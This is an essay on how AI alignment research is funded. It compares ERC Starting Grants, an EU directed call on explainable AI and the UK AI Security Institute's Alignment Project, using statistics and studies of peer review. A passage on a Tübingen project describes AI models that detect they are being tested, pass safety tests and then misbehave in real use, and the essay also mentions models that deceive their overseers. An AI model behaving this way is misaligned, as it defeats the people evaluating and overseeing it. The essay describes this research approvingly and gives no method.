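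The ERC deliberately based the rule on the highest mark instead of the average. A proposal with marks of 4.5, 4 and 2 has the same average as one with three marks of 3.5, but only the first has a reviewer who wants to fund it. Leptin mentions a view that proposals that divide reviewers are more likely to lead to breakthroughs. The rule is sensible for unfamiliar subjects, because one enthusiastic reviewer is enough to get a proposal considered.

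However, the applicant has to find that enthusiast among three readers. Suppose that one panel member in five would give an alignment proposal more than 3.5, and that readers judge independently. The change from four readers to three, which was meant to save time, then lowers the chance of at least one high mark from 59% to 49% (1 − 0.8³). For a mainstream proposal that three members in five would mark highly, the chance falls only from 97% to 94%. A chair would more than make up for the alignment proposal's disadvantage by giving it to the one member who knows the subject.

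The ERC's *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (2026) forbids reviewers to use AI, even a model running on their own computer, to judge a proposal's merit or to summarise it instead of reading the full text. They may use AI to look up the subject of a proposal. For example, a database specialist may ask a chatbot what "scalable oversight" means, but may not ask it to assess the applicant's plan for it.

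### Who may apply, and how often

From the 2027 calls, scientists can apply for an ERC Starting Grant as soon as they have defended a PhD and for ten years afterwards. Previously, they could apply only between two and seven years after the PhD. The Consolidator window now runs from five to fifteen years, so scientists between five and ten years after the PhD can choose either grant. Leptin's reason for the change is that careers differ. A mathematician may have an independent post straight after the PhD, while a biologist may spend five years as a postdoc first.

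Machine learning has a third type, the researcher who goes to work for a company. Under the old rules, someone who finished a PhD in 2018 and joined an AI laboratory would now be too late for a Starting Grant. The alternative was a Consolidator Grant, which requires evidence of research independence, not just the potential for it. Many people with practical experience of aligning large models have this sort of career, and the new window gives them longer to return to a university.

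The longer eligibility window also gives everyone else more time to apply. It used to cover about five years' worth of new PhDs and now covers ten, though a new rule limits each person to one Starting Grant and one Consolidator Grant in a career. The 22.4% rise in applications came before the longer window took effect.

To control demand, the ERC also announced on 16 April 2026 that it would make unsuccessful applicants wait a year longer to reapply than its existing limits required. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, reported that more than 1,000 scientists signed an open letter of protest. It quoted the neuroscientist Bart De Strooper, who argued that the rule discouraged people from proposing their most exciting projects, since failure would shut them out. He called this "fundamentally against the spirit of the ERC".

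Thirteen days after its announcement, the ERC (2026) partly reversed the change. It kept the old limits for Starting, Consolidator, Advanced and ERC Plus Grants for 2027 and widened them only for Synergy Grants. It has not decided the rules for 2028.

### What a B costs

The older limits on reapplying are already strict. Under the European Research Council's work programme, a researcher whose 2026 Starting Grant proposal scored B at Step 1 cannot apply to any of the five main ERC calls for 2027. The ban covers proposals on any topic, so a researcher whose alignment proposal received that score could not apply the next year with a less risky project on image recognition.

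The next chance would be the 2028 call. If the ERC keeps its usual calendar, applicants will submit in autumn 2027 and the winners will sign grant agreements in late 2028. A researcher who first proposed an idea in autumn 2025 would then wait about three years for the money. ERC panel members usually serve every second year, so the researcher may also have many of the same reviewers. A C is worse than a B because applicants who got a C in 2025 still cannot apply in 2027.

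An "A not invited" carries no such penalty, and the work programme lists none for a B at Step 2. The line between "excellent but ranked too low" and "high quality but not sufficient" at Step 1 therefore affects how often a researcher can apply. Suppose two researchers each have a 9% chance of a grant whenever they apply, but the first gets an "A not invited" after every failure and the second gets a B at Step 1. Over six annual calls, the first can apply six times and has a 43% chance of winning at least once, while the second can apply three times and has a 25% chance.

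An unfamiliar topic probably makes the second pattern more likely. A reviewer who doesn't know whether a problem is important has little reason to call the proposal excellent, whereas a good proposal in a well-known area can earn an A and lose to better ones. A careful applicant might therefore propose something conventional first and save alignment for a later grant, which is De Strooper's worry on a smaller scale. The change to feasibility may also matter more than it appears, since an applicant who would once have failed at Step 1 over methods may now fail at Step 2 and be free to try again.

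### A panel for the fundamentals of AI

In September 2026 the ERC announced that it would create an evaluation panel on the fundamentals of AI, explaining that AI-related proposals make up a significant share of those PE6 receives. The 2027 work programme still has the old 28 panels and is the last under Horizon Europe, so the new panel will probably start with the calls of the next EU research programme, which begins in 2028.

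A new panel allows more interviews but brings no new money, because each panel's budget follows demand. Suppose PE6 has 300 applicants, 180 of whom work on AI. A single panel can interview 44 of the 300 (15%). If the AI applicants move to their own panel, each panel can interview 44 people, which is 24% of the AI applicants and 37% of the other 120. The final success rate is the same, but twice as many applicants can explain their ideas in person, which should help those whose ideas are hard to convey in five pages.

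The split would also fix AI's share of the grants. At a success rate of 8.8%, the 300 applicants win about 26 grants. A single panel can give any number of these to AI, but two panels would each have their own budget, so about 16 grants would go to AI and 10 or 11 to the rest of computer science. AI researchers would gain if PE6 has been hard on them and lose if it has favoured them.

The bigger change for alignment may be in the competition. Alignment proposals in PE6 compete with proposals on databases and computer graphics, while in the new panel they would compete with other machine learning proposals. Reviewers there would need less explanation, but they might also have firmer views, including that alignment is not a real scientific problem. The word "fundamentals" fits learning theory and research on how networks work inside more closely than it fits an audit of a chatbot already on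 the market, so such an audit might do better elsewhere.

### What winners' titles can and can't reveal

The ERC does not publish rejected proposals, and reviewers must keep what they read confidential. Only applicants receive the panel's comment and each reviewer's assessment. Any claim about how panels judge alignment proposals therefore rests on indirect evidence.

The easiest evidence to collect is the lists of winners. One could count the titles that contain "alignment", "safety", "robust" or "explainable" and see whether the number rises. But the count would miss most of the relevant grants. Four ERC projects that set out to make learning systems safe have these titles:

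- "From FUnction-based TO MOdel-based automated probabilistic reasoning for DEep Learning" (Kwiatkowska)
- "Reliable Data-Driven Decision Making in Cyber-Physical Systems" (Krause)
- "Data-Driven Verification and Learning Under Uncertainty" (Jansen)
- "Verifiably Safe and Correct Deep Neural Networks" (Katz)

None of them contains any of the four words, though a search for "safe" would find Katz's. Augenstein's "Explainable and Robust Automatic Fact Checking" contains two of the words but is mainly about fact-checking. A search for "align" would also find BrainAlign, the neuroscience project.

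Even a perfect count of winning alignment proposals would not show whether panels had become more receptive to them, because the success rate also depends on the number of applications. If 3 of 30 proposals won in one year and 10 of 100 in another, the number of winners would more than triple while the success rate stayed at 10%. If the number of winners stayed at 3 while applications rose from 30 to 100, the success rate would fall from 10% to 3%.

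Small numbers are a further problem. Even if we knew that exactly 3 of 30 alignment proposals had won, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying success rate would run from about 2% to 27%. Panels could be strongly disfavouring or strongly favouring these proposals, and either would fit that range.

### Who sits on PE6

The ERC publishes the names of its panel members. Mateja Jamnik, who works at Cambridge on how computers reason and explain their reasoning, chaired PE6 for the 2025 Starting Grants (ERC, 2025). Alexandra Silva, a theorist who studies how to prove properties of programs, chaired it for the Consolidator Grants (ERC, 2026). Daniel Rückert, who develops AI for medical images, chaired it for the Advanced Grants (ERC, 2025).

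Two of these three fields are close to safety-relevant research, which fits the ERC's long record of funding verification and explanation. At least one chair would have understood the value of correctness proofs when considering a proposal to prove something about a neural network. None of the three chairs is mainly known for work on alignment. Chairs also don't decide alone, and the names don't show which members read which proposal. The lists make it implausible that PE6 fails to understand safety in the engineering sense, but they are much weaker evidence of how it would receive a proposal on models that deceive their overseers.

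### Reviewers and novelty

Research on peer review in general gives some reason to expect a penalty for unfamiliar ideas. The cleanest evidence is an experiment by Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*. They ran a real competition for medical research money at a leading university and randomly assigned 150 proposals to 142 evaluators. Each evaluator marked 15, for a total of 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. Random assignment matters because the chair of an ordinary panel picks the readers, so a low mark could come from the proposal or from the choice of reader.

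Evaluators gave lower marks to highly novel proposals. They also marked down proposals close to their own field, perhaps because experts see more faults in work they know well. In PE6, alignment proposals should therefore lose marks for novelty but be marked less harshly because the panel has few alignment specialists. By the same logic, a panel full of AI researchers might be stricter with AI proposals than PE6 was. If it were equally strict with all of them, this would do no harm, because the panel would still have to spend its budget.

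In *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research*, Veugelers, Wang and Stephan (2022) studied the ERC. They measured the novelty of applicants' earlier papers by whether these cited combinations of journals that no previous paper had cited together. Applicants with a record of highly novel work were less likely to win a grant, and the penalty fell mainly on those early in their careers. This is uncomfortable for a funder that says it wants high-risk research. All the winners discussed here whose language-model projects had safety as a stated aim held Starting Grants, which are for early-career researchers.

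The study's measure is a poor fit for alignment, though. A paper on deception by language models that cites only other machine learning papers would not count as novel, even if a panel found its subject strange, while a paper that combined neuroscience with economics would count even if it asked a routine question. The study also looks at applicants' past work rather than their proposals, and a panel could like a bold proposal from someone with a conventional record.

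Luukkonen (2012), in *Conservatism and Risk-Taking in Peer Review*, interviewed ERC panel members about how they made their decisions, and concluded that peer review limits the most innovative research almost by its nature, because reviewers have to judge a proposal by what their field already knows. Interviews can't measure the size of this effect, but the explanation is convincing and close to the reason Leptin later gave for removing feasibility from Step 1.

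### Do panels mark alignment down?

It is reasonable to suspect that panels undervalue alignment proposals. They give no marks for preventing harm as such, and in at least some competitions novel work does worse than it should. Deception and oversight, which AI companies treat as central problems, do not appear in the titles of recent Starting Grants in computer science.

However, some very explicit proposals have won. The clearest case is Mirsky's AGI-Safety, which is premised on human-level AI being imminent. A few years earlier, many computer scientists would have called that science fiction. A panel that strongly disliked the subject is unlikely to have chosen it. Bostrom's grant, a decade before, is a weaker example because a panel on environment and population chose it.

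Three Starting Grants on language models clearly have safety as their aim, one from each call: Control-LM in 2024, AGI-Safety in 2025 and AlgoAlign in 2026. Whether that is few depends on how many people applied with such projects. The table shows what to expect if panels treated alignment proposals like any others and every applicant had an 8.8% chance of funding.

| Alignment applicants per call | Expected winners in three calls | Chance of three winners or fewer |
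|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.6 | 73% |
| 20 | 5.3 | 21% |
| 40 | 10.6 | 0.5% |

The ERC has not published the number of alignment applicants per call. If there were ten, three winners is slightly more than equal treatment would produce, but if there were forty, it would be strong evidence of a penalty.

Ten seems more likely than forty. The field is small, and many of its best-known researchers work for AI companies or non-profit groups in the United States and Britain. They would need a host in the EU or an associated country and would have to spend half their working time on the project. They would also wait seven to ten months for a decision, and most applications are rejected. Researchers who could get money faster from a foundation have little reason to apply, unless they want a university career, which an ERC grant can establish.

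Some applicants probably also reword their aims. Someone who studies whether models deceive their users can describe the project as research on "faithful reasoning" or "calibrated uncertainty", and a PE6 reviewer will recognise either as computer science. This needn't be dishonest, since the experiments may be identical. Panels could therefore be funding more alignment research than the titles suggest. The rewording could also mean that applicants expect a penalty for alignment proposals, even if no panel has ever applied one.

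On balance, a shortage of applicants explains the record at least as well as hostile panels do. A severe penalty for alignment proposals looks unlikely after AGI-Safety, but a mild one could go unnoticed. Even if alignment proposals succeeded half as often as others, a statistician would need about 270 of them, or 27 years' worth at ten a year, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

An experiment would be quicker. The ERC could borrow the design of Boudreau and colleagues and give former panel members short proposals in two versions, one describing the work as alignment and the other describing the same work as robustness or reliability. If each member were randomly assigned one version of each proposal, any difference in the marks would come from the wording.

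## Investigator-led grants compared with directed calls

If too few researchers propose alignment projects to the ERC, a funder that wants more can set money aside for the subject. The European Commission did something like this in 2024 with a call on explainable and robust AI. In July 2025 the AI Security Institute, a British government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, launched a fund only for alignment research.

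### The EU's 2024 call on explainable and robust AI

Ideal-ist, a network of advisers on EU funding, gives the full text of the Commission's call on its page *Explainable and Robust AI (AI Data and Robotics Partnership) (RIA)*. Applicants had to aim either to make AI systems more robust and reliable, with some awareness of the limits of that robustness, or to make them more explainable and accountable. The Commission also suggested methods, though applicants could use others. Its list runs from fine-tuning to brain-inspired computing, so nearly any machine learning group could have found something on it.

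The Commission was stricter about how the projects had to work. Each group of organisations had to:

- include experts from the sectors in which it would test its methods and, where appropriate, social scientists or humanities scholars who could deal with problems such as racial bias;
- reserve staff time and money for a separate EU "innovation challenge" on the same subject, and take part in it;
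- follow the EU's ethical principles for AI from the earliest stages of design;
- track its progress with benchmarks and numerical targets;
- share its results through public platforms.

The technology also had to advance on schedule from level 2 or 3 on the EU's nine-point readiness scale to level 4 or 5. Dham's *Explainable & Robust AI*, a set of slides from the EU's delegation to India, describes level 2 as a formulated concept and level 5 as a large prototype that works in a realistic environment. A project to prove a theorem about why networks generalise would have difficulty meeting this requirement, even if the theorem were useful.

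The call had a budget of €15 million, enough for two projects of €7.5 million. The Commission received 131 proposals, and the 92 that passed its quality threshold asked for €673 million, or 45 times the budget. It chose three of the 131, a success rate of 2.3%, which is about a quarter of the rate for the ERC's latest Starting Grants. The winners needed 15 points out of 15, and eleven other proposals scored at least 14. A proposal could be 45 pages long, compared with 16 pages, including the CV, for a Starting Grant.

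Two of the winners are RobustifAI and AIXPERT. According to CORDIS, RobustifAI has about €9 million for three years, shared among 18 partners. That averages about €500,000 per partner, or €167,000 a year, compared with €300,000 a year for the holder of a full Starting Grant.

AIXPERT is building a platform that can be wrapped around many kinds of AI model to make them explainable, and will test it in healthcare, recruitment, manufacturing, educational robotics and the creative industries. The deliverables listed in CORDIS's *An agentic, multi-layer, GenAI-powered backbone to make an AI system explainable, accountable* include a report on existing explainability methods and a definition of users' requirements and the pilots. Such documents help a funder to see that 17 organisations are doing what they promised, but they also take up time that a small group could have spent on research.

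Directed projects normally run pilots in many sectors. *EU-funded projects addressing the challenges of trustworthy AI* (2026), published by HaDEA, the EU agency that manages the projects, describes AIXPERT and five others, which together have 25 test areas. Four of the six will test their work in healthcare. None of the descriptions mentions models that deceive their overseers, or the oversight of systems more capable than the people overseeing them. Those subjects are also missing from the titles of recent ERC Starting Grants in computer science. A directed call helps a neglected problem only if the officials who write it pick that problem, and here they picked explanation and robustness, which already had plenty of researchers.

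Officials can also cancel a topic or cut its budget. An earlier version of the same topic had a budget of €30 million and was due to open in November 2023, according to Ideal-ist. The Commission cancelled it that month, and the version that opened in April 2024 had half the budget.

### The Alignment Project

The AI Security Institute's fund, the Alignment Project, is narrower in subject and much less prescriptive about method. The Institute wants research on how to build AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and stays under human control. Applicants choose their own questions and methods within that subject, so the fund combines the two models.

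The first round drew more than 800 applications from 42 countries, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Staff shortlisted 101 based on relevance, feasibility, innovation, team capability and "actionability", then helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets before outside experts reviewed the full proposals. Sixty received funding, about 7.5% of those who applied. The ERC does not give applicants this kind of help, and its panels do not score proposals on relevance to a problem chosen by the funder.

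The fund started with just over £15 million and has grown to £27 million. If the full £27 million went to the first 60 projects, the average would be £450,000, roughly a third of a Starting Grant. The true average is probably lower, because the Institute has planned a second round.

Three of the 60 projects show how varied the fund is:

- LawZero, a non-profit organisation founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a "Scientist AI" in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning.
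- The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying the theory of incentives to AI. One of their questions is what an AI system should remember, because engineers can make a system forget things, which nobody can do with an employee.
- The physicists Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are studying how to make training more predictable. Ordinary training methods can end in many different solutions, and it is hard to tell in advance which one will come out. Theirs is designed to follow a known probability distribution.

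The second and third of these would fit on a list of ERC projects. The economists' project resembles Jiarui Gan's ERC-funded work on principals and agents.

One objection to the fund concerns its backers, which include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business as well as public bodies and charities. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. These companies know which problems are pressing, but they also have a stake in which ones get attention, a conflict of interest the ERC doesn't have.

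### Three group leaders in Tübingen

Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Jonas Geiping, who lead groups at the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, Germany, won a two-year grant from the British government as part of the Alignment Project. The grant pays five researchers to work full time on the funded work, according to the institute.

The team wants to measure and reduce test awareness, a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. A model with this ability can pass safety tests and still misbehave in real use. The team has promised to publish benchmarks, methods for detecting test awareness inside a model, recipes for deliberately training models to show it, and code for steering models away from it. Work of this kind is hard to find among the ERC's Starting Grants.

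Andriushchenko also has $1 million from Coefficient Giving, the American charitable funder called Open Philanthropy until 2025. The ELLIS Institute's *PI Maksym Andriushchenko awarded funding from Coefficient Giving* describes the purpose only as his AI safety research, which covers autonomous AI agents and rigorous evaluations. The funder chose the field and the researcher, and apparently left most other decisions to him.

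He finished his PhD in 2024 and started his group in September 2025, which was too soon after his PhD for an ERC Starting Grant under the rules at the time. The first Starting Grant call open to him closed in October 2026, with final results due in August 2027. The Alignment Project announced its first awards before that deadline. He and his colleagues can still apply to the ERC for later work. For a new group, quick money from a directed fund may make a strong ERC proposal possible by paying for the early results that convince a panel.

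The table compares the three larger schemes.

| | ERC Starting Grant | 2024 EU call | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the question | The researcher | The Commission sets the topic and outcomes | The Institute sets the problem, applicants the question |
| Size | Up to €1.5 million, plus any top-up | About €7.5 million per project | At most about £450,000 on average |
| Team | One Principal Investigator and a group | 17 or 18 organisations in the two projects above | Varies; eight people in Tübingen |
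| Time to money | 14 months from deadline to signature | 8½ months from deadline to AIXPERT's start | Less than about a year from launch to awards |
| Length | Up to 5 years | 3 years | 2 years in Tübingen |
| Freedom to change course | Wide | Narrow, because of agreed pilots and deliverables | Within alignment |
| What the team must deliver | Open publications, a data plan and reports | Benchmarks, demonstrations and shared results | Outputs agreed for each project |

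AIXPERT's dates come from *AIXPERT*, a page by ILSP, the Greek institute that leads the project. The figure of eight and a half months understates the wait under the directed call, because it leaves out the time researchers spent waiting for the Commission to write the call. The wait was about eighteen months counted from November 2023, when the cancelled version should have opened. An ERC applicant with a new idea waits at most a year for the next deadline.

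### What an ERC grant holder is free to change

The ERC's funding rules determine how much freedom grant holders have in practice. A Starting Grant reimburses the project's actual costs, plus 25% for the host's overheads, so a full grant of €1.5 million leaves about €1.2 million for salaries, travel and computing. The holder can ask to move money between types of cost as the work changes, according to the European Research Council.

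An Advanced Grant is a lump sum. The holder can spend it in any way that gets the agreed project done. The ERC pays for the work carried out even if the research fails, which matters in a field where many ideas will fail.

Equipment is awkward to fund under both investigator-led grants and directed calls. Applicants normally have to budget for depreciation, the value the equipment loses during the project. If a group buys a €200,000 server two years before its grant ends, and the university writes it off over four years, the grant covers only €100,000. The ERC can make exceptions for equipment bought specially for the project, but applicants have to list and justify it in the proposal, several years before anyone knows which machines will be worth having. Groups can avoid the problem by renting computing time.

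### From October 2026 to 2033

The latest Starting Grant call has this timetable:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 October 2026 | Proposals due |
| 11 May 2027 | Results of Step 1 |
| 24 August 2027 | Final results |
| 22 December 2027 | Planned date for signing grant agreements |
| Early 2028 | Most projects start |
| Early 2033 | Five-year projects end |

A researcher who submitted a proposal in October 2026 will be hiring people for that project in 2028. Whether the delay matters depends on how fast AI advances, and forecasters' timelines for that differ by decades.

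At the short end, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November 2026. Every author thinks AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. At the long end, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) asked when AI will outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens this century. The median expert answered 2050. That milestone is more demanding, which explains some of the gap but surely not all of it.

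Under the first forecast, the milestone will probably arrive before the ERC has signed any agreement from this call. Under the second, fourteen months is a small part of a 24-year wait, and the project will end 17 years before the milestone.

If a project produces useful results at a steady rate for five years from January 2028, and the milestone comes at the end of 2029, only 40% of the results will arrive in time. A funder that could start the same project a year earlier would get 60%. If the milestone comes in 2050, all the results will arrive in time with either funder. Someone who gives the early date a 30% chance and the late one 70% should expect 82% of the results in time from the slow funder and 88% from the fast one. The delay matters, but the slow funder could easily make up for it by funding a better project.

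Results go out of date at different rates. A measurement of how one model behaves in 2026 will be of only historical interest by 2030, but a proof about a whole class of networks will still be true. Slow funding therefore does the least harm to the theoretical and mathematical work that the ERC already supports most readily.

### The case for letting researchers choose

Researchers usually know better than officials which problems are ready to be solved. An official can see that deception by AI systems is important, but it takes someone who works with the models to know that a certain measurement has just become possible or that a popular approach has stopped working. Thomas Henzinger's 2011 grant treated robustness as continuity, years before anyone would have thought to write a call about image classifiers. It is hard to predict which theoretical work later research will build on, a point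 made by one side in the dispute over learning theory.

More time also lets people take risks. Suppose a bold idea has a 30% chance of working each time a team tries a new version of it, and each try takes about eighteen months. The team has a 70% chance of having nothing to show after one try and a 34% chance after three. Most people would choose a safer project if they had time for only one try, but might take the risk if they had time for three.

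The best-known evidence for this comes from medicine. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) begins with the geneticist Mario Capecchi, who in 1980 asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two and told him to drop the third, which was about altering chosen genes in mammals. He put almost all his effort into it anyway. Four years later the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice", and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the work. Scientists who ignore such advice and fail are rarely written about, so this case doesn't show how often ignoring it succeeds.

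For a fairer test, the three economists studied 73 biologists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American charity, appointed as investigators between 1993 and 1995. The charity funds "people, not projects". Most of these appointments lasted five years, the first review was lenient, and anyone who lost the position got two more years of money to wind down. The economists compared the biologists with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes but still relied on ordinary NIH grants, which typically last three to five years and are hard to renew after a failure.

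The charity picks very good people, so simply comparing its appointees with the prize winners would prove little. The economists estimated each prize winner's chance *p* of having been appointed, using factors such as earlier successful papers, and weighted them in proportion to *p* / (1 − *p*). A prize winner with a 50% chance gets a weight of 1, and one with a 20% chance gets 0.25. They then compared how each group's output changed after the appointments.

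By this estimate, the programme led the Hughes investigators to publish 39% more papers overall and 97% more in the most-cited 1%. They also published 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before the appointment. One would expect this if they were taking bigger risks, but it is hard to explain if the charity had simply picked scientists who would have succeeded anyway. Their research subjects changed more too.

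The study doesn't settle how well ERC grants work. The charity may have picked people who were about to branch out anyway. Its investigators also had much more money than the others, and they published no more papers per dollar. Like the charity's funding, an ERC grant is long and flexible, but the panel picks a project as well as a person. Holders also can't renew a Starting Grant and have to compete again from scratch when it ends.

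The two groups had similar results for the first three years after the appointments, and the Hughes investigators did better only after four or five years. Such a delay is awkward for AI safety in particular. If a Starting Grant beginning in early 2028 followed the same pattern, the benefit would appear around 2032, shortly before the grant ended.

Other evidence suggests that a long grant isn't enough by itself to encourage risk-taking. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) offered academics hypothetical grants with randomly varied terms and asked how each would affect their research. Longer grants made academics more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure (a permanent post). Starting Grants go to the researchers least likely to have tenure, who will still need a job when their five years of funding end.

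Senior researchers may not use the freedom to take risks either. Veugelers and colleagues, in work quoted in Marginal Revolution's *A new study of the European Research Council* (2022), found no significant rise in risk-taking among holders of Advanced Grants. Researchers may find it easier to say in a survey that they would take risks than to take them.

Myers and Tham also found that longer and larger grants made researchers care less about speed. In most of science that is probably healthy, since researchers often hurry because they are competing for the next grant. It is less welcome in AI safety research if the AI Futures Project is right that superhuman AI could arrive within years.

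### The case for a named budget

Judging proposals by excellence alone can leave a neglected problem unfunded even when every decision is sensible. Suppose a panel can fund ten of 100 proposals, and the only two about a neglected problem rank 12th and 30th. The panel can defend funding neither, because the ten it chose were better. But if four of those ten address the same popular question, replacing the weakest of those four with the 12th-ranked proposal might do more good, and the panel isn't allowed to take that into account. Next year, the two rejected applicants may propose something more popular.

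The ERC sets its panel budgets according to what applicants ask for, so a problem that nobody proposes to work on gets no money from it. For such a problem to be funded, someone has to decide that it matters and deliberately pay for work on it, as happened with test awareness in Tübingen.

The obvious worry about directed calls is that scientists don't change direction easily. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, measured this with data on the NIH, which runs open competitions but also publishes calls on particular topics. If scientists apply only to calls close to their existing work, or only when the sums are very large, then changing topic must be hard for them. Myers estimated how much extra money it would take to compensate them for a given change of direction.

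A 2018 draft quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) estimated that getting a scientist to shift their research direction by one standard deviation, described as a qualitatively small difference, takes a four-fold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year. This implies an increase from about $330,000 to $1.33 million a year. The published abstract omits the figure but still describes the switching costs as large.

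This result supports the claim that selecting for excellence alone won't steer scientists towards a neglected problem, because they have strong reasons to stay where they are. But it also suggests that a modest directed fund can't move many of them. However, Myers found that more productive scientists pursued the targeted grants, which may more than make up for the extra cost. In his draft, the balance of costs and benefits looked about the same for directed and undirected research.

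Researchers who change topics for a targeted grant may not stay with the new one. According to the American Council on Science and Health's *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?*, which summarises the study, the targeted grants raised publications by 16 to 24%, but many scientists returned to their old interests when the funding ended. On that evidence, a two-year grant might lead to little alignment research after the two years are over.

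I'd expect switching to be cheaper in machine learning, though nobody seems to have measured it.

A biologist who changes topics may have to breed new mice, while a researcher who moves from robustness to test awareness can keep the same computers and most of the same code. The Alignment Project drew its 800 applications with fairly small grants, which suggests that not every applicant needed an extra million a year. Small grants may have been enough partly because the Institute lets people use the methods they already know. Bergemann and Morris still work on the economics of information, and Silverstein had already helped to develop the training method that her project will test. They had to apply their methods to a new problem, which is a much smaller change than learning a new field.

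A funder can also avoid the cost of getting researchers to change subject by funding people who haven't settled on one yet, such as new doctoral candidates, who have no old topic to go back to. Five full-time researchers in Tübingen may do more for the field in the long run than five professors who each spend a fifth of their time on it.

### What happens to people who just miss an ERC grant

Neither case provides much evidence of what a grant adds. If the winners would have done the same work without one, the choice between investigator-led grants and directed calls matters less than it seems.

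Ghirelli, Havari and colleagues (2023), in *The Long-Term Causal Effects of Winning an ERC Grant*, estimated the effect of winning a grant in the ERC's 2007 to 2013 calls. Their sample was 6,777 Starting and Advanced Grant applicants who reached Step 2 of the evaluation, of whom 3,683 won. They compared applicants ranked within a few places of the funding cut-off and followed them for up to nine years. If a panel can fund 20 grants, the applicants it ranks 20th and 21st are probably about equally good, but only one is funded. Across many such pairs, any later difference between winners and non-winners should therefore come from the grant.

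They found no significant difference between winners and applicants who just missed out in the number of papers, papers in top journals or citations, except in physics Starting Grants, where winners did better on some measures. Winners went on to get more EU grants, but both groups had about the same total number of funding sources, so the other applicants seem to have found money elsewhere. The data cover the number of grants and not their size, so winners may still have had more to spend.

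That comparison only covers people near the cut-off, so the team also compared all the winners with the better half of the rejected applicants, looking at how each group's record changed over time. In this comparison, winning did help in some fields, including chemistry, medicine and earth sciences, and the gains seemed to come from the top-ranked applicants. Many of these fields need expensive laboratories or fieldwork. The study has no separate category for computer science. Most of it was presumably counted under mathematics or engineering, and neither of those showed clear gains.

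For AI safety, the result suggests that one more Starting Grant for a marginal candidate may not add many papers. But paper counts are the wrong outcome here, because what matters is whether the grant changed what someone worked on, and the study didn't measure that. A rejected alignment researcher who moved to image recognition might publish just as much, and would then look the same in these data as one who stayed in alignment. The team also says it found no credible way to measure whether the grants led to riskier or more ground-breaking work.

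The Alignment Project could test whether its own grants change what researchers work on. It funded 60 of its 101 finalists, so in a couple of years somebody could compare the share of winners still working on alignment with the share among the other 41. If the shares were 80% and 60%, the gap would be just large enough to distinguish from chance. If they were the same, the money probably went to people who would have done the work anyway.

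Earlier studies that Ghirelli and colleagues review suggest that a grant is likely to matter most where rejected applicants have no other source of funding. In Chile, when one national fund was practically the only source of research money, winning a grant led to about two extra papers. Researchers found similar effects in Argentina and among former Soviet scientists after the Soviet Union collapsed. In Europe, by contrast, banks, hospitals, the ERC and the Commission all pay for work on explainable AI. Test awareness has fewer funders, so a euro spent on it is more likely to pay for research that would not otherwise happen, whichever kind of call it comes from.
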